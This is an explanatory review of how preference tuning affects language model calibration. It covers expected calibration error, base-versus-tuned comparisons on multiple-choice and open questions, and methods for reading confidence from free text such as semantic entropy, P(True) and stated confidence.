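# Calibration loss in long-form and open-ended generation after preference tuning

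## Calibration, preference tuning and the limits of multiple-choice tests

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and picking tokens according to those probabilities. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users can then use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

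Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on human judgements of which answers are better. Since 2022 researchers have known that models trained this way tend to be overconfident on multiple-choice exams, where the raw model had been close to calibrated. But people usually ask assistants for explanations, summaries and biographies rather than answers to multiple-choice questions, and it is much less clear whether the loss of calibration extends to that kind of writing.

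### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A model makes a prediction and attaches a confidence p to it, meaning its probability that the prediction is correct. Perfect calibration is then the condition

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

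If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 should be right. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all predictions that are right, regardless of confidence.

No finite test can check this condition at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, and inside each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model traces the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

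ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take an invented test of 100 questions:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.10. Most of it comes from the 50 answers to which the model gave nearly 100% confidence, because one in five of those was wrong. The model was slightly underconfident on its 20 least confident answers, which adds to the ECE instead of offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere.

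A low ECE doesn't by itself show that a system's confidence scores are useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that on yes/no questions, a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Many papers therefore add another score, such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidences) or AUROC (how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones).

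The ECE also depends on how it is calculated. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Some studies score only the option the model chose and others score the probability of every option, which changes the result a lot. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.20 when only the chosen options count and 0.10 when all four do. It is therefore mostly a mistake to compare ECEs across papers, and more useful to compare two versions of one model under the same procedure.

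### From base model to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss on example instructions and good answers to them. Preference tuning then trains the model on judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

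The pretraining loss gives a decent reason to expect a base model to be calibrated. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is known to be lowest, in expectation, only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident, it could lower its loss by giving its top answer less probability on just those questions. Pretraining should correct such an error, at least where the model can tell which questions those are. Nakkiran and colleagues rigorously prove one step of this argument and have only partial support for the others.

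Preference tuning has a different objective from next-token prediction. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of a certain kind of question and B to the other 30%, and that the model cannot distinguish the cases. Next-token loss is lowest when the model assigns 70% probability to A and 30% to B. If preference tuning rewards right answers, the model gets the highest expected reward by answering A every time, so nothing in the reward itself preserves the 30% probability on B. Tian and colleagues similarly describe reinforcement learning as pushing probability towards the most preferred answers and away from the relative frequencies of the possible answers.

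### The GPT-4 result and its successors

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic saw the effect in 2022, in what they called a quick experiment. Their RLHF models looked very miscalibrated on three evaluations, but a single rescaling of the probabilities largely fixed this. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave the better-known demonstration. OpenAI tested the pretrained and post-trained GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and plotted the probability each model gave each option against how often that option was correct. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

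If OpenAI computed the value 0.074 from the same bins as the plot, it counts all four options. Under that rule, a model that was certain of every answer and right 85% of the time would score only 0.075. GPT-4 wasn't necessarily certain of everything, but the comparison shows that the scale is compressed and that the loss was larger than 0.074 suggests.

Post-training apparently did not reduce GPT-4's knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, OpenAI measured an average of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model. These questions were different from the MMLU subset, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable, but they suggest a loss of calibration without a general loss of accuracy. GPT-4's confidence was also still informative outside MMLU. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to medical licensing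 questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

GPT-4 is by now an old model, and the leading companies have not kept up the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, went through the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The newer evidence comes from models whose developers publish both the base and the instruction-tuned weights. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran six such pairs on MMLU:

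| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six pairs. The tuned models in the table answered through their chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. The template accounts for about 0.027 of the average rise in ECE of 0.158. The other 0.131 remains when the tuned model gets the same plain exam prompt as the base model.

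None of these results isolates the effect of preference tuning, because an instruction-tuned release has been through several kinds of training, and at least two of the others can do similar harm. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT alone can degrade calibration significantly, even though it uses the same loss as pretraining. The paper suggests that fine-tuning does this by making the model's internal representations of different prompts less diverse. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces human preferences with an automatic check of the final answer, may do so too. In the mathematical tests of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models grew more confident during that training, and overconfidence that was already severe became worse. OpenAI published no GPT-4 curve for a checkpoint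 between SFT and reinforcement learning, so the tenfold rise in GPT-4's calibration error can only be attributed to post-training as a whole. To attribute a loss of calibration to preference tuning, a study needs a checkpoint pair, the same model saved just before and just after that stage.

### Accuracy loss and calibration loss

People who say that tuning made a model "worse at knowing what it knows" may be conflating changes in accuracy, in confidence, and in the match between the two. The invented test above has a separate measure for each. The model got 73 of 100 questions right, with an average confidence of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.10.

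Suppose tuning leaves every answer unchanged but raises every confidence to 0.97. Accuracy is still 73%, but the ECE rises to 0.24, so the model has lost only calibration. If the model instead gets only 60 questions right and its confidence drops to 0.60 on every answer, it has lost accuracy but is perfectly calibrated. If it gets 80 right and reports 0.97 throughout, it is more accurate than before but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.17. The six pairs show this pattern on MMLU. Finally, if confidence stays the same and accuracy falls, the ECE can rise even though tuning didn't change the model's confidence. Anyone who measures only the ECE will mistake that loss of accuracy for a rise in confidence.

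In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), Gemma 3 12B was much less well calibrated after instruction tuning on two benchmarks, although its accuracy rose on one and fell on the other. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 63.3% and ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.325. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% and ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.533.

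The MMLU-Pro figures can be used to roughly estimate each model's average confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so the base model's average confidence must have been between 0.40 and 0.45. If the tuned model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.93. On that assumption, confidence more than doubled while accuracy fell by two and a half points, so the drop in accuracy explains almost none of the calibration loss. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration for base models across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests.

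### Why lettered answers are a special case

On a multiple-choice exam, the model's whole answer is one token. Its confidence in B is the probability it assigns to "B", which anyone with access to the probabilities can read directly. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing. They would not expect a calibrated response without the options, because the probability would be split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

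When a model spreads its probability over several wordings of the same answer, it is harder to compare its confidence before and after tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues use the capital of France as an example, where a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose a base model gives these wordings 40%, 35% and 20%, so it is 95% sure of Paris. After tuning, it writes the full sentence 95% of the time. The probability of its most likely string has risen from 40% to 95%, but its confidence that the answer is Paris hasn't changed. A study that measured confidence by the exact string would report a large shift when only the wording had changed. Researchers have to measure confidence in the meaning some other way, for instance by sampling many answers and counting how many agree, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

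Listing the options makes a question easier, because the model only has to compare a few concrete candidates, one of which is always right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, picked the new option too rarely. These were base models, so preference tuning can't explain the result. The excellent calibration of base models on exams is therefore probably due partly to the format, and they may be less well calibrated in free text even before preference tuning.

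Free text also makes it harder to compare a base model fairly with its preference-tuned version. OpenAI limited its comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF to multiple-choice questions, noting that its method of sampling free responses probably favoured the model that could follow instructions. A base model asked for a biography may well continue the text with something else.

Length also makes calibration harder to measure. A biography can have the right birthplace, the wrong university and a prize year that is off by one. The text as a whole is then neither simply correct nor incorrect, and readers could infer very little about any one claim from a single confidence score for the whole text. In 2023 *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* described the calibration of long-form generation as an open area of research. In 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still listed as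 unsettled both what counts as the model's confidence in an open-ended text and what counts as the text being correct.

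## Ways to read a model's confidence from free text

When a model answers in its own words, no single token gives its confidence in the whole answer, so researchers commonly use one of five measures. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Semantic confidence counts how many repeated answers agree in meaning. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is, and linguistic confidence is how sure its prose sounds.

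The answer to "What is the capital of France?" can also appear in a longer text, such as a paragraph that also covers France's population and history. Researchers then split the paragraph into atomic claims, usually with a language model, and score each claim separately. An atomic claim is a short statement that can be true or false by itself.

### Sequence probability

The probability of an exact string is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens before it:

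P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

This signal takes the least extra computation of the five, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But it requires access to them, which companies don't always give. OpenAI did not release them for GPT-4 when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the tests reported in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

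The trouble is that the probability belongs to a string rather than to an answer. Suppose a model divides its probability like this (the numbers are invented, and the token counts leave out the marker that ends an answer):

| Answer | Tokens | Sequence probability | Length-normalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 6 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
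| "Lyon" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model can be 90% sure that the answer is Paris without giving any single wording a sequence probability above 0.50. If it answers in a full sentence, the sequence probability might be only 0.15. Longer text makes the problem worse, since a paragraph of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a sequence probability of about 0.6%.

Many researchers therefore normalize for length by taking the T-th root of the probability of a T-token answer, which gives a typical probability per token. In the table, this reverses the order of the three right answers, so the least likely wording gets the highest score. The four scores add to 1.96, so they can't be the probabilities of competing answers. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalization but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

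The simplest version for one claim in a longer text multiplies only the probabilities of the words in that claim. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this product mixes three kinds of uncertainty. After "The capital of France is", a model may split its probability between naming the city and describing it, between synonyms, and between different cities. Only the split between cities bears on whether the claim is true.

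Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to keep only that part. At each word, the procedure looks up the model's most likely alternatives and substitutes them one by one. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then compares each altered text with the original. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it makes a rival claim of the same type, and a neutral one changes the subject. The score is

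CCP(word) = P(alternatives that entail the original) / P(alternatives that entail or contradict it)

where the word the model actually wrote counts as entailing. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.55, "Lyon" 0.05, "located" 0.25 and "home" 0.15. "Located" and "home" would start a different claim, so they drop out, and the CCP is 0.55 / 0.60, or 0.92. The score for the whole claim is the product over its words, with function words such as "the" fixed at 1.

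CCP needs token probabilities but no second answer from the model. But it takes the preceding text as given, so a model that has already named the wrong country may complete the sentence with great certainty. The product still shrinks as claims get longer, so ten content words at 0.95 each give 0.60. Fadeeva and colleagues use the score to flag claims whose score crosses a threshold set on separate validation data. This only requires the score to rank claims properly, whereas calibration would require 60% of the claims that score 0.60 to be true.

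### Semantic confidence and semantic entropy

The obvious repair for the split over wordings is to add them up. Nakkiran and colleagues do this with what they call a collapsing function, B, which maps a question and a string to one of a set of answers. In the example, B maps all three right wordings to *Paris* and the fourth string to *Lyon*. The probability of an answer is then the sum over its strings, and semantic confidence is the probability of the likeliest answer:

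semantic confidence = max over answers k of Σ P(string | question), summed over all strings that B maps to k

For the table above, this gives 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90. Nobody can list every string a model might write, so researchers draw many samples from the model, apply B to each, and take the share of samples that give the most common answer. For B, Nakkiran and colleagues use a strong language model prompted to extract a short answer from each sample.

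The procedure needs only text, so it works on models whose probabilities are not available. It requires a separate generation for each sample, plus the grouping. Small samples are noisy. If the true share is 70%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The estimate also tends to be too high when no answer is clearly the most likely. If two answers are equally likely, one of them will appear in at least six of the ten samples about three-quarters of the time. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens also affect the estimate, because they remove some of the rarer answers.

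People often mention semantic confidence in the same breath as semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They ask a model which protein a certain cancer drug targets, for example, and get the right variant on some attempts and a wrong one on others. Their method also samples answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if, in the context of the question, each entails the other. The method then measures the spread over all groups:

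semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

With natural logarithms, the invented distribution has an entropy of 1.21 over its four strings and 0.33 over its two meanings. A simpler discrete version, which needs no token probabilities, replaces P(meaning) with the share of samples in each group.

Semantic entropy reflects how the probability is spread across all the answers, while semantic confidence reflects only the top answer's share. If a model gives Paris 60% and Lyon 40%, its semantic confidence is 0.60 and its semantic entropy is 0.67. If it gives Paris 60% and four other cities 10% each, the confidence is still 0.60, but the entropy is 1.23. But an entropy of 0.67 doesn't predict how often the answer is right, so it can't be plotted on a reliability diagram until it is converted into a probability. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) draws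 the distinction in general terms, treating uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no true value to check against, and confidence as the model's belief that a particular prediction is correct.

Semantic entropy is good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for it, against 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). All six models were chat or instruction-tuned, so their samples still varied in an informative way after tuning. However, AUROC does not measure calibration.

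Both measures depend heavily on the rule for grouping answers. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a model that is completely certain of an answer and can support it with many different facts. One sample might read "Paris, where the National Assembly sits", and another "Paris, where the president lives". Neither sentence entails the other, so a test of mutual entailment puts them in different groups, and the model looks as uncertain as if it had named two cities. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem with a question about the launch of a television service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the method classed the answer as a confabulation.

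When a short answer exists, a function that extracts only that answer avoids the problem with supporting facts. Wang and Holmes propose a more general method, in which the researcher picks a similarity measure that reflects what matters for the task, and the system gives the candidate answer with the highest average similarity to the model's samples. That average is its confidence. The model is calibrated if, on average, the answers are as similar to the true answers as they are to the model's own samples. This extends the ECE to tasks such as translation, where calling an output right or wrong makes little sense.

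No grouping rule helps when the sampled answers agree on something false. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model had low semantic uncertainty because its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. A misconception learned from training data will have the same effect. Confident agreement on wrong answers is the overconfidence that a calibration study is meant to detect, so in such a study it isn't a defect of the measure.

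### Agreement on a single claim

For long answers, researchers can't group whole paragraphs, since hardly any two will have the same meaning. The most direct alternative is to generate several new paragraphs from the same prompt and check how many of them support the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write this as

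confidence in claim s = (1/m) × Σ η(paragraph j, s), summed over m new paragraphs

where η is a score between 0 and 1 from a natural language inference model. They compare three choices of η, which differ in how they treat silence. Say that six of ten new paragraphs name Paris as the capital, one names Lyon and three don't mention the capital at all. If η is the probability that the paragraph entails the claim, the confidence is about 0.6, because silence counts against the claim. If η is the probability that the paragraph doesn't contradict it, the confidence is about 0.9, because silence counts in its favour. A third option divides the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities. For a silent paragraph both of these may be close to zero, and then the ratio is rather arbitrary.

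A claim can get a low score merely because the model seldom mentions that detail. The score therefore partly measures the model's uncertainty about which facts to mention, which Fadeeva and colleagues wanted to remove.

Bouchard and colleagues also test more elaborate variants. One splits the new paragraphs into claims too and compares each original claim with its closest match in every paragraph. Another draws a graph that links claims to the paragraphs that entail them, and scores each claim by how central it is in the graph. Both work without token probabilities, but neither consistently beat the plain entailment check.

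Another approach turns each claim back into a question. Farquhar and colleagues chose it because a resampled sentence of a biography might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. They first have a language model list the claims in a paragraph. For every claim, two prompts each ask for three questions that the claim might answer. Given the text so far, the original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. The researchers compute the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, then average it over the six questions.

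The procedure generates 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims in the 21 biographies. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided", the procedure sets uncertainty to its maximum.

Asking a direct question about a claim avoids the problem of samples that don't mention it, and short answers leave little room for supporting facts. Most of the errors come from poorly chosen questions. "What is the capital of France?" is a good test of the claim that Paris is the capital, but "What is Paris known for?" would draw varied answers even from a model that has no doubt about the claim. The method also measures how consistently a model answers a set of short questions, which may differ from how sure it was while writing the paragraph.

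### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a procedure in which a model judges its own answer. They sample an answer, such as "Paris", then show the model the question again with that proposed answer and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The answer's wording affects P(True) less than it affects sequence probability, because P(True) comes from a single token whether the proposed answer is "Paris" or a full sentence.

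P(True) requires one extra pass through the model and access to one token probability. Without that access, researchers can ask the model the same question several times and count its answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the measure of confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues found that base models' P(True) was poorly calibrated, and typically close to 50%, when the prompt had no worked examples. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics, where the answers are long. A study that compares a base model with its tuned version without giving either one examples could therefore mistake the base model's trouble with the format for uncertainty about its answer.

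P(True) is easy to apply to a claim. Fadeeva and colleagues ask the model whether the claim is true. Farquhar and colleagues turn the claim into a question, regenerate answers to it, and list those answers as brainstormed ideas before asking whether the claim is true. Both methods evaluate the claim as a separate statement, so the prompt may need some of the surrounding text to identify who "he" is or which year "that year" refers to.

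### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model for its confidence, as a percentage or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven options from "very low" to "very high" and map them to 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. Because "very high" maps to 1, a model counts as overconfident even if 95% of the answers it rates "very high" are correct. The model also can't express 90% confidence, because the scale has no value between 0.83 and 1.

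Asking a model to state its confidence takes a few extra tokens and no access to its internals. The researcher can quote a single claim and ask for a number expressing the model's confidence in that claim alone.

A model's stated confidence is itself generated text and need not match the probabilities the model computes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, and that it conflates having information about one's own uncertainty with being able to put that information into words. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than conditional probabilities in RLHF models. But in all six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran on MMLU, the stated percentages had a higher ECE than the probabilities of the answer letters. Their test was unusual because the models had to rate all four options separately,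 including the three wrong ones.

### Answers shown as the model's own

P(True) and stated confidence both require someone to show the model an answer, and it makes a difference where the answer appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six tuned models the same answers twice, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked for a confidence each time. The models were consistently surer of answers in the assistant's turn. The table gives the average difference in percentage points:

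| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Seven-word scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, each option in turn | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU without options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

Calibration got worse as well. On MMLU without options, the setting closest to free text, ECE was higher by 0.063, 0.148 and 0.181 respectively when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The effect varied a lot between models. On ordinary MMLU, the stated percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

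Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the models implicitly trust whatever they have generated. But on ordinary MMLU, the researchers inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen, so an answer's placement there was enough to raise confidence even if the model hadn't written it. The confidences also made little sense as probabilities. Averaged over the models, those for the four mutually exclusive options added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the procedure, and to between 135% and 243% in the user's.

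The effect complicates comparisons before and after tuning. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to tell their own tokens from someone else's. The chat template now provides one by labeling the user's and assistant's turns. A base model works without these labels, so a study that puts the tuned model's answers in the assistant's turn biases only the tuned model's results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer to the user's turn, which reduced overconfidence without retraining. They tested only questions with objectively correct answers and leave open whether the same happens in more subjective writing.

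### Linguistic confidence

Most users never ask for a probability. They read "It's definitely Paris" or "I think it's Paris, but I'm not certain" and draw their own conclusions. To measure linguistic confidence, researchers have human readers or another language model rate how sure an answer sounds, and convert the ratings to numbers. This requires only the text and one round of rating. (The seven-word scale above is a form of stated confidence, even though its values are words, because the model picks them in reply to a direct question.)

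When a rater converts a model's wording into a probability, the number depends on the rater, since people don't agree on what probability "I think" expresses. A one-word answer such as "Paris" is even harder to rate, because a rater may take the lack of hedging as certainty when the model was only being brief. Instructions about length can also change the tone. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for brief answers because it otherwise gave long and heavily hedged ones.

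In a paragraph, the rater must also decide which claims a hedge applies to. In "France's capital is probably Paris, and its population is about 68 million", the word "probably" applies to the capital but perhaps not to the population. A general warning at the end of an answer applies equally to every claim, so it can't help a reader pick out a false one.

### The size of the loss depends on the signal

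Tuning can change one of these signals without changing another. As the Paris example showed, a change in style alone can raise sequence probability while semantic confidence stays the same. That change can look like an improvement in calibration. If the invented model above is right on 90% of such questions and learns to always write the full sentence when it means Paris, its sequence probability goes from badly underconfident to perfectly calibrated.

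*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports that instruction tuning consistently raised answer confidence and worsened likelihood-based calibration in three matched pairs of base and tuned models. The models' written justifications also became more alike across samples, although the variety of words within them rose in some cases and fell in others. The greater similarity between samples could by itself raise a claim-level confidence score based on their agreement.

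Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, applying several procedures to the same MMLU questions. The table gives the rise in ECE from the base model to the tuned model in its chat template. On lettered questions, sequence probability is the probability of the letter.

| Model | Letter probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Seven-word scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
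| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.27 | +0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.36 | +0.63 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Every signal got worse in every pair, but by very different amounts. P(True) alone suggests that tuning did little harm to Qwen3 4B's calibration and severe harm to Gemma 3 4B's. The ECE of stated percentages rose by 0.20 for Qwen3 4B and 0.26 for Gemma 3 4B. Part of the reason is that the base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. The table reflects all of post-training rather than preference tuning alone, but it shows why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every calibration result to name the signal behind it. On the same questions, tuning raised Qwen3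 4B's ECE by 0.05 on one signal and 0.20 on another.

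## Short open questions asked before and after tuning

Short answers to factual questions are the easiest free text to score, because the whole answer is usually either right or wrong. Researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after tuning, without listing any options, to test whether the calibration loss seen on multiple-choice exams also occurs here, and it often does. In the largest such study, nearly all base models were well calibrated and many tuned ones were overconfident, and in a model line that separates the training stages, calibration worsened at the DPO stage. But two other studies found little extra harm, so the effect probably depends on the model, the training recipe and how confidence is measured.

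### Two generations of Llama

Tian and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version, which was tuned with RLHF. They asked both models 1,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

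The chat model was generally worse calibrated than the base model. Wang and Holmes report that ECE rose by 0.1 to 0.2 on all three datasets. The chat model's ECE was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. If the reported rise and these values come from the same measurement, the base model was close to calibrated on TriviaQA but already had an ECE of at least 0.2 on TruthfulQA. The chat model's confidence was also less useful than the base model's for deciding which questions to skip.

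Wang and Holmes revisited this experiment in 2024 with Llama 3.1 70B. They added two datasets, NQOpen and CoQA, and removed trivia questions whose answers had probably gone out of date, such as who holds a certain office. The models could answer in several sentences, as long as they kept to one line. For each question, the researchers drew ten samples and used GPT-4o mini to judge how well a randomly chosen answer agreed with each one. They took the average agreement as the confidence, and used agreement with the reference answer in place of correctness.

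By this measure, instruction tuning harmed calibration much less than in the Llama 2 comparison, except on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA was also the only dataset on which tuning significantly improved the answers, so the tuned model was both more accurate and worse calibrated there, as the tuned models in the six pairs were on MMLU. Selective prediction, answering only the questions with the highest confidence, worked about as well or better after tuning on every dataset. Wang and Holmes conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of instruction tuning on calibration.

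Gemma 2 27B was often better calibrated after tuning. On TriviaQA and SciQ, its answers seemed to vary about as much as before but to be right more often. An overconfident base model becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises while its confidence stays the same, so tuning can improve calibration without making the model more cautious.

Both comparisons use finished releases, Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had been through SFT as well as preference tuning. Neither study tested an intermediate checkpoint.

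### Stated confidence against sampled answers

Tian and colleagues' better-known result covers only tuned models. They asked five assistants for a short answer and the probability that it was correct, and compared this stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the ECE of both confidence measures.

| Assistant | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
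| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases, though often by a small margin. The gains were much larger when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each and the researchers scored only the most likely one. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ then dropped to 0.056, and stated confidence beat sampling in 14 of the 15 cases. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research finding that people become less overconfident if they have to consider alternatives. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before answering did not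 noticeably help.

This table compares stated confidence with sampling within each tuned model and includes no base models, so it can't show whether preference tuning harms the calibration of stated confidence. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling, meaning it was closer to the model's accuracy on average, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, calculated after rescaling the confidences, was 0.186 for stated confidence and 0.156 for sampling (lower is better).

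Wang and Holmes got the opposite ranking. In their tests of tuned models, sampling generally had a lower calibration error than either stated confidence or P(True), with TruthfulQA the only exception. The prompt may explain much of the conflict. Wang and Holmes let the model answer first and asked for the probability in a second turn, so that all methods would score comparable answers. When Tian and colleagues tried a two-turn prompt on GPT-3.5, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, compared with 0.256 for sampling and 0.234 when the model gave its answer and probability together. On TruthfulQA the two-turn prompt still beat sampling slightly, at 0.431 against 0.451, which matches the exception Wang and Holmes found.

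### Over 650 evaluations

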